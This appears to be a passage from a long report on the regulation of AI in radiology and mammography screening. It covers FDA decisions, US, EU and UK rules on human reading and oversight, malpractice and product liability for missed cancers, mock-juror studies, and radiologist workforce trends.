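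Harrison.ai complained that Americans get less capable software. It argued that manufacturers often cut their products down to a few narrow tasks for the American market, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. In its later reply to the FDA, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai contrasts these products with software sold elsewhere that looks for more than 100 findings on one X-ray.

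Radiologists were mostly unconvinced. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) acknowledged the problem but opposed the exemption as inadequate and potentially harmful. The American College of Radiology stopped short of rejecting the idea, but relayed its members' worry that hospitals and practices would have to check the software, work for which they receive no dedicated payment. A large teaching hospital might be able to do these checks, but a small practice would have to trust the manufacturer.

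On 1 April 2026, the FDA denied a request to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) review, after a comment period that drew more than 45 responses (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). The agency argued that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the law didn't allow it (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* gives the fullest account of the reasoning.

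The FDA wrote that one clearance doesn't show that a company can develop its next product competently. For one type of detection or diagnosis software, the agency had first put on hold every product it cleared over several years, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies that made these products already had a clearance. Harrison.ai interprets the same statistic as a sign that the FDA's expectations are wrong.

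Both readings fit a 100% hold rate. A hold means that reviewers want more information, and all of these products were eventually cleared. The figure doesn't show whether the holds made them safer or only delayed them. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI products in 2025, so companies can clearly get clearance through this route. Still, the statistic weakens the case for the petition, which proposed to treat an earlier clearance as evidence of competence, because companies with an earlier clearance were still submitting inadequate tests.

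### Can radiologists tell when the software has changed?

The petition claimed that radiologists readily detect software changes that could affect safety, by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA rejected this because nobody may yet know whether the patient has the disease when a radiologist reads the scan, so the radiologist may be unable to recognize a wrong output. It gave the example of mammography, where a radiologist often can't tell a correct alert from a false one without a biopsy.

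A rough calculation supports the FDA. A radiologist who reads 480 mammograms a year, the average needed to meet the federal minimum, will see about three cancers a year if 6 in 1,000 women have cancer. If an update cuts the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, it will miss about one more cancer among that radiologist's patients every three and a half years. The radiologist will notice that miss only if they find the cancer without the software's help.

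The petition has a point about cruder faults. The AIMS researchers took only about two weeks to correct the threshold that made the AI flag too many women. A jump in alerts is easier to notice than a missed cancer, because every alert creates work and a missed cancer triggers no alert.

A doctor can be the right person to decide about a patient without being able to measure the software's error rate, so the FDA's refusal doesn't necessarily conflict with its own definitions, which leave decisions to the clinical user. The refusal means that having a doctor check each result doesn't replace testing before sale. It also weakens the assumption that these checks are enough to keep a product safe in use.

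Harrison.ai still wants a lighter standard of evidence. Companies often run studies in which several doctors read the same cases with and without the software. Harrison.ai supports a proposal to rely mainly on tests of the software alone, because clinicians routinely check its output. The American College of Radiology suggested a similar approach if the FDA granted the exemption and restricted use to qualified doctors.

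The experiments described earlier are a strong argument against this. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists but didn't make them more accurate on average. A test of that AI alone would have had excellent results but wouldn't have shown what happened when radiologists used it. For software that a doctor uses, studies with doctors measure what patients receive. Tests of the software alone would be more relevant if it worked without a doctor, which the petition didn't propose.

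The FDA pointed companies to a narrower option, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan once instead of reviewing each update. A regulation on quantitative imaging software, published in June 2026, requires the labelling for these plans to include a version history and explain how users will learn of changes. Harrison.ai answered that the plans don't solve its main problem, because a company still needs the same evidence to bring a product that covers many findings to market.

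### A named physician for every American mammogram

Even if the FDA cleared software to report mammograms on its own, American clinics couldn't use it that way under the current mammography rules. eCFR's *§ 900.12 Quality standards* (2026), current to 15 July 2026, requires every report to name the physician who interpreted the mammogram. An older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) defines an interpreting physician as a licensed physician who meets the federal qualifications.

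The qualifications are detailed. Before reading independently, most new interpreting physicians need:

- a medical licence
- certification in a suitable specialty, or at least three months of training in mammography
- 60 hours of education in the subject
- 240 examinations read under supervision within six months

After that, they have to read at least 960 examinations every two years and complete about 15 hours of further education every three years. Someone trained on ordinary mammograms needs another eight hours of training before reading a new type, such as tomosynthesis.

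These rules are stricter than England's about the reader's profession, since even an experienced radiographer can't take the physician's place. They are looser in that they require one reader instead of two, set no minimum time per mammogram, and don't require the physician to form an opinion before seeing the AI result. A physician who glanced at each image and accepted the software's category might well comply with the rule on reports while deciding very little.

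Mitchell Katz has proposed that radiologists in New York's public hospitals check only the mammograms that AI finds abnormal. His proposal would therefore need a change in federal regulation as well as a newly authorised device. No equivalent federal rule reserves the reading of retinal photographs for physicians, which is partly why IDx-DR could enter ordinary clinics. The American Medical Association's billing codes also include one for retinal imaging with autonomous analysis, so IDx-DR has all three permissions.

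### The European certificate and the AI Act

In the European Union, medical software needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation, which has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or an unnecessary operation, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The boundary between IIb and III is open to argument, because a missed cancer can kill. For Class IIa and above, the manufacturer hires a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices.

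Vara's certificate for clearing normal screening mammograms is in Class IIb, and its earlier certificates were too, according to The Next Web. The software's class didn't change when it was certified to close cases itself, because European classes are based on how much harm a wrong decision could do, not on whether a doctor or the software makes it. The manufacturer describes the doctor's role in a statement of intended purpose, which the notified body examines. American law sets the doctor's role in the public definition of each device type. In Europe, much depends on one company's certificate and on an assessment that outsiders usually can't see. Vara hasn't said which notified body assessed the software.

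Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. The requirement was postponed and will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Vara presents ATMON, its monitoring system, as the oversight that the Act demands. Its press release says the Act "will require" this, while its chief executive's post says it already does. The Next Web agrees with the press release and calls Vara "early rather than compliant".

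Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it generally doesn't require somebody to check each result. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a list of suspects, where two people must confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Legislators didn't write the same rule for medical images, which is a good argument that system-level monitoring can be enough.

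Vara's version has two difficulties under Article 14. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation", but a radiologist can't reverse a clearance she never sees. The article also calls for oversight by people. If ATMON detects a fault and returns a site to full reading by itself, that is a useful safety feature, but software is doing the overseeing.

A programme could probably meet both objections by making a named radiologist responsible for the alerts, with the authority to suspend the AI, and by letting staff pull any cleared mammogram for reading. With these measures, system-level monitoring seems compatible with the Act. The requirement that oversight be effective is harder to meet, because it depends on whether anyone can find out that the AI is missing cancers.

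In a letter to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (2025), which runs a national registry for monitoring AI, recommends testing new software on old cases first, then on a limited number of current patients, before full use. The hospital then tracks how often the AI agrees with its radiologists. If performance falls below a set limit, the hospital informs the manufacturer, audits a sample and, where patients are at risk, goes back to the earlier version or suspends the software.

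All of this uses the radiologist's final report as the main reference standard. A mammogram that AI clears alone has no such report, so the programme has to rely on the slow and costly checks described earlier, interval cancers and random samples. The letter also mentions outputs, such as risk scores, that even a radiologist who reviews the case can't easily verify. For those, reviewing individual cases has limited value, and monitoring groups of patients may be the only real check.

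With the CE mark, Vara can sell throughout the EU, but each country still sets its own rules for medical practice and screening. Germany, for example, requires two readings.

### The United Kingdom asks for a trained person

British law on X-rays gives doctors a smaller role than American mammography law does. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, which apply in Great Britain, require the employer to ensure that a clinical evaluation of each patient's exposure is recorded. The employer decides who may carry out the evaluation, and that person needs suitable training but not a medical degree. Reporting radiographers interpret many X-rays in NHS hospitals. The regulations are usually read as requiring a human evaluator, so AI can help with an evaluation but can't supply it alone.

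The British rule therefore covers more kinds of images than the American one, applying to chest X-rays as well as mammograms. Great Britain accepts devices with a European certificate, so a company may be able to sell autonomous software there, but a hospital would still need someone to evaluate each image.

NHS breast screening also requires double reading, though neither reader has to be a doctor. A service that replaced one reader with AI would not meet this requirement, even if the other reader were a consultant radiologist.

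The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening, concluded in 2021 that the evidence wasn't good enough to use AI to read mammograms in the NHS programme. In February 2025, the government announced EDITH, a trial of AI in breast screening planned to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 centres. AIMS has since added British evidence on AI as a second reader, but at least one person still reads every mammogram in that design, so it provides little support for leaving any unread by a person.

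The table shows the regulatory position on the uses discussed here. An entry in the middle column means that device law permits AI to make the decision, but a national screening programme may still refuse to use AI that way.

| Place | What AI may decide alone | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Whether an adult with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy | Every mammogram, which a qualified physician must interpret, and all decisions that follow from triage, detection or diagnosis software |
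| European Union | That a screening mammogram is clearly normal (Vara) or that a chest X-ray is normal (ChestLink), where national rules allow it | Every screening mammogram that the AI doesn't clear, and in Germany every screening mammogram, read twice |
| England | Nothing in routine breast screening or X-ray reporting | Every X-ray, and two trained readers for each screening mammogram, neither of whom has to be a doctor |

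## Who is liable when a grade is wrong?

When an AI system misses a cancer, the patient can usually sue the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer, but has to prove something different against each. Permission to sell or use the system doesn't settle which of them pays.

### Doctors, hospitals and manufacturers

A claim against a doctor is normally for negligence. The patient has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor's conduct fell below the standard of care, and that this caused the injury. The standard is what the law expects of a reasonably competent doctor in the same circumstances, so a wrong grade alone doesn't prove negligence. If many competent pathologists would have graded the same borderline gland as pattern 3, a pathologist who did so has a good defence, even if the cancer turns out to be aggressive.

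Courts rely on expert witnesses to say what a competent doctor would have done. In England, doctors have a defence if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did (the Bolam test) and that opinion withstands logical analysis (the Bolitho test). NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the English health service, says in its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that both tests still apply when a clinician uses AI.

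English courts have been strict about screening. In Penney v East Kent Health Authority (2000), the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence over three women's cervical smears, which screeners had passed as normal. The trial judge first decided what the slides showed, then asked whether a competent screener could have been confident enough to call them normal. A screener who dismissed a correct AI alert would find it harder to claim such confidence.

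A claim can fail even when the error is obvious, because the claimant must also prove that the error caused the harm. Suppose that 10 of 100 women with a certain cancer die of it if screening finds it, and 25 die if a doctor finds it two years later. If a woman dies after a missed diagnosis, the chance that earlier treatment would have saved her is 15 in 25, or 60%. That meets the usual requirement that the error more likely than not caused the harm. If late diagnosis led to only 15 deaths, the chance would be 5 in 15, or about 33%, and her family would lose in many courts. Some American states instead compensate patients for the lost chance itself.

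A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence. Many American radiologists are independent contractors, and then the patient may have to show that the hospital presented the radiologist as its own. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for instance by buying a poorly tested product. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, thinks an NHS trust probably couldn't escape liability by blaming a defective AI tool, because the trust has a duty of care that it can't pass to anyone else. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) summarises this view. The Taskforce's statement doesn't bind courts, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence them.

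Manufacturers face product liability, which requires the patient to prove that a product was defective but not that anyone was careless. But under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a separate AI program might not count as a product, although an X-ray machine with built-in AI might. The Law Commission plans to review the definition of a product. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports a warning from the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, that clinicians could be held solely liable for a defective system.

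### Following or rejecting the AI

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, analysed what happens when AI recommends a treatment. The answer could depend on whether the AI recommended standard care, whether its advice was right for the patient, and whether the doctor followed it. This gives eight combinations. In four of them, the patient gets the right treatment and has no injury to sue over. The other four are these:

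| AI recommended | Right for this patient? | The doctor | Is the doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | rejected it and gave nonstandard care | Yes |
| Standard care | No | followed it | No |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | rejected it and gave standard care | No |
| Nonstandard care | No | followed it | Yes |

In every row, the doctor is liable if the harmful care was nonstandard, whatever the AI recommended. Doctors are therefore safest using AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes any advice that is better than current practice. Price and colleagues expected this to change as doctors came to accept AI. In a passage that HealthExec quotes, they predicted that relying on AI would become a defence well before courts held doctors liable for rejecting it.

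Ordinary people may already accept that defence. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested similar scenarios on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). In each scenario, a cancer patient was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected the chemotherapy dose recommended by an AI system. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

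The Americans gave an average rating of 5.45 for accepting standard advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. For nonstandard advice, the ratings were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, a difference that could be due to chance. German doctors' opinions matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These doctors also rated rejecting standard advice lower than accepting it, at 5.31 against 6.03. Tacconelli and colleagues call the doctors' ratings of accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice equivalent. But the confidence interval for that difference extends to 0.67 points, almost as large as the 0.72-point penalty for rejecting standard advice, so the sample is too small to support much of a conclusion.

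The analysis by Price and colleagues fits treatment better than grading. A prostate risk score that favours surveillance when guidelines favour surgery is nonstandard advice in their sense. But if a radiologist overlooks a brain bleed, the dispute is about whether a competent radiologist would have seen it. If the AI correctly marked the bleed, that is evidence that it was visible, although software may also detect things no radiologist could.

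Doctors might also be liable for not using AI. The UK taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who, for no logical reason, doesn't use a system that is good at finding tumours. For now, such a radiologist would probably have a defence in England, since many responsible radiologists still work without AI.

### Have courts decided any of this?

No published judgment appears to have settled who is liable when an AI system misreads a medical image. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions on physical injuries involving AI or other software, many of them outside medicine. The courts did not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software.

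The closest case is Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation (2023). Physicians used heart disease screening software that classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal". He died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right one themselves. It dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the software company, partly because the software licence, which the patient never saw, left the final decision to physicians.

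Newer lawsuits are at an early stage. Two American patients had strokes after sinus surgery with TruDi, a navigation system to which Acclarent had added AI. On 21 September 2026, a Texas appeals court refused Acclarent's petition over redacted parts of documents in one lawsuit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*. The court didn't decide whether the AI had injured anyone, and Acclarent's owner denies that it did. In England, NHS Resolution has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor, according to an opinion article cited by *Augmentation or erosion?*.

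Settlements are another reason for the lack of judgments. In an Oregon case with no reported AI involvement, a jury awarded $7.8 million after a radiologist twice missed a mass on a woman's annual breast-screening images. She later died of lung cancer. According to Hindustan Times' *Grieving Portland family awarded $7.8 million after doctor missed a cancerous mass*, her husband had turned down several settlement offers that would have required him to stay silent and accept that the facility wasn't at fault. If he had accepted, the public might never have heard of the error. The first disputes over imaging AI could easily end in confidential settlements.

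### What mock jurors decided

With so few real verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the larger radiology experiment in NEJM AI in 2025. They described a lawsuit over a missed brain bleed to 652 people and one over a missed lung cancer to 682. Each person read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

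| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors learned that 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and jurors learned that 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A correct AI alert clearly hurt the radiologist's defence in the brain bleed case. An AI miss made no clear difference unless jurors also heard the AI's error rate. Telling jurors about the AI's false alarms removed the alert's effect in the bleed case. In the cancer case, it lowered the share siding with the patient by less than six points, which could be chance with only about 136 people in each group. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic"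 and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes.

The error rates are relevant evidence, but jurors can easily misread them. If half of the alarms are false, a flagged patient has an even chance of a brain bleed. That is a strong reason to look again, yet in the experiment this error rate helped the radiologist who had dismissed the alarm.

In mammography, where cancer is rare, both error rates would tend to favour the defence. Even a program that called every mammogram normal would be wrong only about 0.6% of the time, compared with 1% in the experiment. False alarms are also far more common. In the AIMS study of past mammograms, about 86% of the women flagged by AI had no cancer diagnosis within 39 months. A defence lawyer could quote both figures accurately, but jurors could not tell from them whether the radiologist being sued should have seen the tumour.

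*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in Nature Health in 2026, reports a second experiment by the same group. It varied how the radiologist worked. The 282 participants read about a patient with stroke symptoms. AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered permanent brain damage. About 75% of participants (106 of 142) found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result already available. The share was 53% (74 of 140) when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI result, which is close to the 56.3% in the earlier study when the same case involved no AI.

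The two versions differed in the number of readings and in whether the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI result, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered to jurors. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors might see two readings as careful judgement and a single reading as passively deferring to the AI. But the radiologist disagreed with the AI in both versions, so deference can't be the whole explanation.

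The participants read brief stories and answered without hearing opposing experts, seeing scans or deliberating together. Real jurors might be more forgiving if they heard a radiologist explain why the bleed was hard to see.

Deliberation could also increase the effect of an AI alert. If twelve jurors were drawn at random from the people in the brain bleed study, then before any discussion, most of them would favour the patient 56% of the time if the case involved no AI, but 92% of the time if AI had flagged the bleed. Initial majorities often prevail, so a 17-point difference in individual opinions could become a much larger difference in verdicts. The experiments are good evidence that an AI alert changes how people see the radiologist, but weak evidence of how often patients would win.

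### The incentive to agree

A radiologist who knows these results has a reason to agree with an AI alert even when it looks wrong. Baird makes this point in Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, and says that patients then face anxiety and follow-up tests, and health costs rise for everyone. Patients rarely sue over an unnecessary recall, so fear of a lawsuit mostly encourages radiologists to recall patients.

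If arbitrators in the AIMS arbitration study had tried to protect themselves from lawsuits by recalling every woman the AI flagged, they would have sent about 25 more healthy women for tests for each additional woman with cancer they recalled. Some added caution would still have been good medicine, because the AI had marked a cancer in the right place in about half of the women with cancer whom they dismissed. Those women could now show the marked images to a court.

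Reading the image both before and after seeing the AI result might reduce this pressure, though there is only weak evidence that it makes doctors more accurate. It also takes longer, and Bernstein describes it as a trade-off that each practice has to weigh (*AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability*, AJMC, 2026). It could backfire if a radiologist recorded a suspicious spot and then dismissed it because the AI found nothing, since the patient's lawyer would have written proof that the radiologist had seen it. Neither experiment tested that case.

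NHS Resolution recommends recording the reasons for following or overriding an AI result. This seems sensible, since a note such as "the marked area is unchanged since 2021" is a much better defence than no note. Hospitals should also record which software version they used, or nobody may be able to reproduce the result years later.

### Europe's new product liability law

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, will make it easier for patients in the European Union to sue manufacturers. It explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products, so for years the outcome of a claim may depend on when a hospital's software reached the market.

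Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its instructions, its foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. One missed cancer wouldn't normally prove a defect, because nobody can expect software to find every cancer. A patient would have a much better case if the software missed far more cancers than its documentation claimed on the type of X-ray machine used for her mammogram.

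To find that out, she needs information that only the company may have. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant information, with protection for trade secrets. For a mammogram that AI had cleared, this could include her suspicion score, her clinic's threshold and the results of the company's monitoring.

The directive also requires courts to presume a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company has to prove otherwise. This could matter a great deal with neural networks, since Mello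 and Guha found that American plaintiffs often lose because they can't identify the specific flaw in the software.

Manufacturers stay responsible for software they still control after the sale, including for failing to provide updates needed to keep it safe. A company that sets a clinic's threshold and monitors its performance, as Vara does with ATMON, would therefore struggle to argue that the clinic was responsible for a later decline in accuracy. Patients normally have three years to sue after they learn of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. Their rights expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

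Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, a patient there generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, although national courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

The directive doesn't cover the negligence of doctors or hospitals. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to get evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, including those against organisations that use AI. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against hospitals therefore still depend on each country's own rules, while claims against manufacturers will become easier across the EU.

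### American manufacturers and the clearance route

In the United States, whether a patient can sue the manufacturer depends partly on how the FDA reviewed the device. Federal law stops states from adding their own safety requirements to some medical devices, and lawsuits under state law can count as such requirements. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a device with 510(k) clearance, because that process tests whether a device is equivalent to an older one, not whether it is safe. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), it blocked most claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the strictest review.

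Most radiology AI has 510(k) clearance, so its manufacturers don't get the protection from most lawsuits that comes with premarket approval. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether manufacturers of De Novo devices, such as IDx-DR, get it. If the FDA required premarket approval for software that clears mammograms without a radiologist, the manufacturer would probably be protected from most lawsuits, and the patient would have no radiologist to sue. Congress or the FDA would need to consider this before allowing such a product.

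The company behind IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, voluntarily carries malpractice insurance for the system and accepts liability for injuries the system causes. The American Medical Association (AMA) has argued since 2019 that makers of autonomous diagnostic systems should do this.

*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA went further and called for laws to shield physicians when AI injures a patient despite being used as intended. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data, and it wants hospitals or insurers that require doctors to use a product to be responsible for its harmful errors. The AMA lobbies for doctors, but its demand about required products is reasonable, because a doctor who has no choice about a tool can't avoid its risks. The shield is harder to justify for assistive AI, because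 the intended use includes a doctor checking the result, and a badly written law could protect a doctor who had barely looked.

Manufacturer liability for breast screening could be expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten women with cancer whose mammograms AI wrongly cleared received $500,000. At the rates of known missed cancers in PRAIM and AITIC, payouts would cost about $9 to $28 per cleared mammogram, which could use up much of the money saved on reading. A manufacturer that accepted liability would therefore have a strong financial reason to choose a cautious threshold.

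Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, would instead make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, provided the hospitals had access to the information they needed. One reason is that the same software can perform very differently from place to place, and a hospital can test it on its own patients, whom the manufacturer may never see. Mello and Guha suggest dividing the cost by contract, with developers paying for errors in the software's output and hospitals paying for misuse or poor deployment. In 2024, they thought hospitals had the bargaining power to get such terms because many developers were competing for their business.

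### One missed cancer under three arrangements

Suppose a 60-year-old woman has a screening mammogram that shows a small cancer, but the AI gives it a low suspicion score, so nobody calls her back. Eighteen months later she finds a lump, and the cancer has spread. Her legal position depends on the arrangement, even though the AI makes the same mistake in each.

| Arrangement | Who called the mammogram normal | Whom she could sue | What she has to prove, besides causation |
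|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive AI | A radiologist who saw the AI result | The radiologist, the hospital and possibly the manufacturer | A competent radiologist would have recalled her, or the software was defective |
| AI as second reader | A radiologist and the AI | The same | The radiologist was negligent, the hospital was unreasonable to replace the second human reader, or the software was defective |
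| Autonomous triage | The AI alone | The hospital and the manufacturer | The hospital chose, set up or monitored the software carelessly, or the software was defective |

When a radiologist using assistive AI misses a tumour, the case is close to ordinary malpractice. The patient's expert has to persuade the court that a competent radiologist would have spotted the tumour. The radiologist can point to the AI's low score as evidence that it was hard to see, but remains responsible for the reading. The manufacturer will argue that its software was only an aid and that the radiologist made the decision.

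When AI is the second reader, she can make the same claim against the radiologist and also argue that the hospital should have kept a second human reader. In England this would be a strong argument on breach of duty, since the NHS programme requires two human readers, but causation would be difficult to prove. In the European review, one reader caught 75% of cancers and two caught 83%, so a second human catches only about a third of the cancers that a single reader would miss. On those figures alone, she can't show that a second person would probably have found hers. She would need an expert to testify that her tumour was more visible than most missed cancers.

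Under autonomous triage, no radiologist reads her mammogram, so she can't blame a radiologist's reading. An American clinic that cleared her mammogram this way would have broken the federal rule that a physician must interpret it, so she would have a strong claim. In a European country that allowed autonomous triage, she would have to look for fault in the hospital's decisions, such as ignoring a warning from the monitoring system or using the software on a machine that the certificate didn't cover. A hospital that followed the certificate and responded to every warning would have a good defence.

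The manufacturer is the only party left to sue. Under the new directive, she could obtain records of how the software performed and would find it easier to prove a defect. But the company could answer that its software misses a small, published share of cancers, that regulators accepted that rate, and that hers was one of those missed. A court might still decide that women are entitled to expect software to catch a tumour that any competent radiologist would have seen. If it doesn't, she could get no compensation for a mistake that would have won her the case if a radiologist had made it.

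## How does AI change what radiologists and pathologists need to know?

Courts judge a radiologist by what a competent colleague would have seen, which assumes that there are colleagues who can read an image well. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, said that "we should stop training radiologists now" because machines would read medical images better than people within five years, according to CancerWorld's *How AI is assisting not replacing radiologists*. He has since said that he meant one task, not the whole profession, according to the newspaper Al Bayan's summary of a Fortune report.

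### Ten years after the forecast

The UK is short of radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the country has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs and expects the gap to reach 40% by 2030. The NHS consultant radiologist workforce grew by 4.3% in 2025, to the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultants, according to the college's *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every NHS radiology department answered. Complex imaging, such as CT and MRI, grew by 9% in England in the latest financial year.

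That estimate comes from the radiologists' own professional body, and it measures need, not vacant posts. In 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze, double the share in 2024, so a hospital can be short of radiologists and still not hire any. Young doctors don't seem discouraged, as there were about 11 applicants for each training place in 2025, compared with 4 in 2013.

American figures show a similar pattern. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reports that the average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026). WFTV's *Are radiologists in demand?*, a weaker source, states that about half of American radiologist vacancies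 went unfilled in 2023. It also cites a projection that the number of radiologists will rise from 37,500 to 47,000 by 2055, an increase of 25%, while imaging grows by up to 27%. The shortage would then persist but hardly widen.

Hinton was wrong about the date, but his claim about accuracy seems to have held up better. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI outperformed most of the radiologists. Hinton's mistake was to assume that software that reads images well would make radiologists unnecessary.

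### Why demand rose

Most of the growth in imaging has little to do with AI. Populations are ageing, and Americans over 65 have at least twice as many scans as younger people, according to Issue Number One, a student publication. Clinical guidelines recommend more scans than they used to. In England, CT scans from emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, although attendances per person stayed about the same. The Royal College of Radiologists suspects that doctors sometimes order a scan instead of examining the patient or asking a senior colleague. Fear of lawsuits also encourages American doctors to order scans.

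AI has so far done little to reduce the work. Three quarters of UK departments use it, and over half use it to help interpret images, but nearly three quarters of that group report no effect on workload. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist in Michigan, told Issue Number One that he makes more decisions every day because he has to check AI's output.

Even if AI did save time, demand could absorb the savings. Imaging grew when scanners became faster and cheaper, as *AI and Radiology's Evolving Clinical Role* points out. Economists call this the Jevons paradox: when a resource is used more efficiently, people may use so much more of what it produces that they need more of the resource overall. But it protects radiologists' jobs only if the additional scans still need a radiologist:

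$$\text{reading time} = \text{scans} \times \text{share that radiologists read} \times \text{time per reading}$$

Complex imaging in the UK has grown by an average of 5.9% a year since 2020. At that rate, there would be 77% more scans in ten years, and AI would have to take over about 44% of the reading time just to keep radiologists' reading hours at today's level. AI is a long way from doing that for CT and MRI, since the products described earlier that can report alone handle only mammograms, chest X-rays and retinal photographs.

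Radiologists in breast screening have less protection from losing work to AI. The programme decides which women to invite and how often, so cheaper reading doesn't by itself create more mammograms. The AI strategy in the Córdoba trial cut readings by 63.6%. A programme that adopted it would need far fewer hours of reading unless it also invited more women or screened them more often. We therefore can't infer much from today's shortage of radiologists about jobs in a programme where AI clears most mammograms alone.

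Reading takes up only 48% of British consultants' time. They spend another 16% in meetings where specialists discuss patients together. Those meetings have grown from about 4 hours a week in 2015 to 6.4 now, so the advisory part of the job was growing with little influence from AI.

### Proposals for a new job

In a 2016 JAMA article summarised in *Radiologists and Pathologists as 'Information Specialists'*, Saurabh Jha and Eric Topol proposed that radiologists voluntarily hand AI simple tasks such as screening CT scans for lung cancer. Radiologists and pathologists would become "information specialists", who use images as only one way to learn about the patient. Jha and Topol also wanted to merge the two specialties, according to the same summary, but expected resistance because each has its own training, traditions, accreditation and payment. In a later article, they described a radiologist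 who explains imaging findings alongside the patient's genetic and physiological data, according to AuntMinnie's *How can radiologists prepare for future of AI*.

*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) points out that radiologists have no formal training in genomics and limited exposure to tissue diagnosis. A radiologist who signed a conclusion based on imaging, genomics and tissue would have the training to question only the imaging part. Merging the specialties could fix this, but would presumably lengthen training, which already takes 5.8 years on average in the UK.

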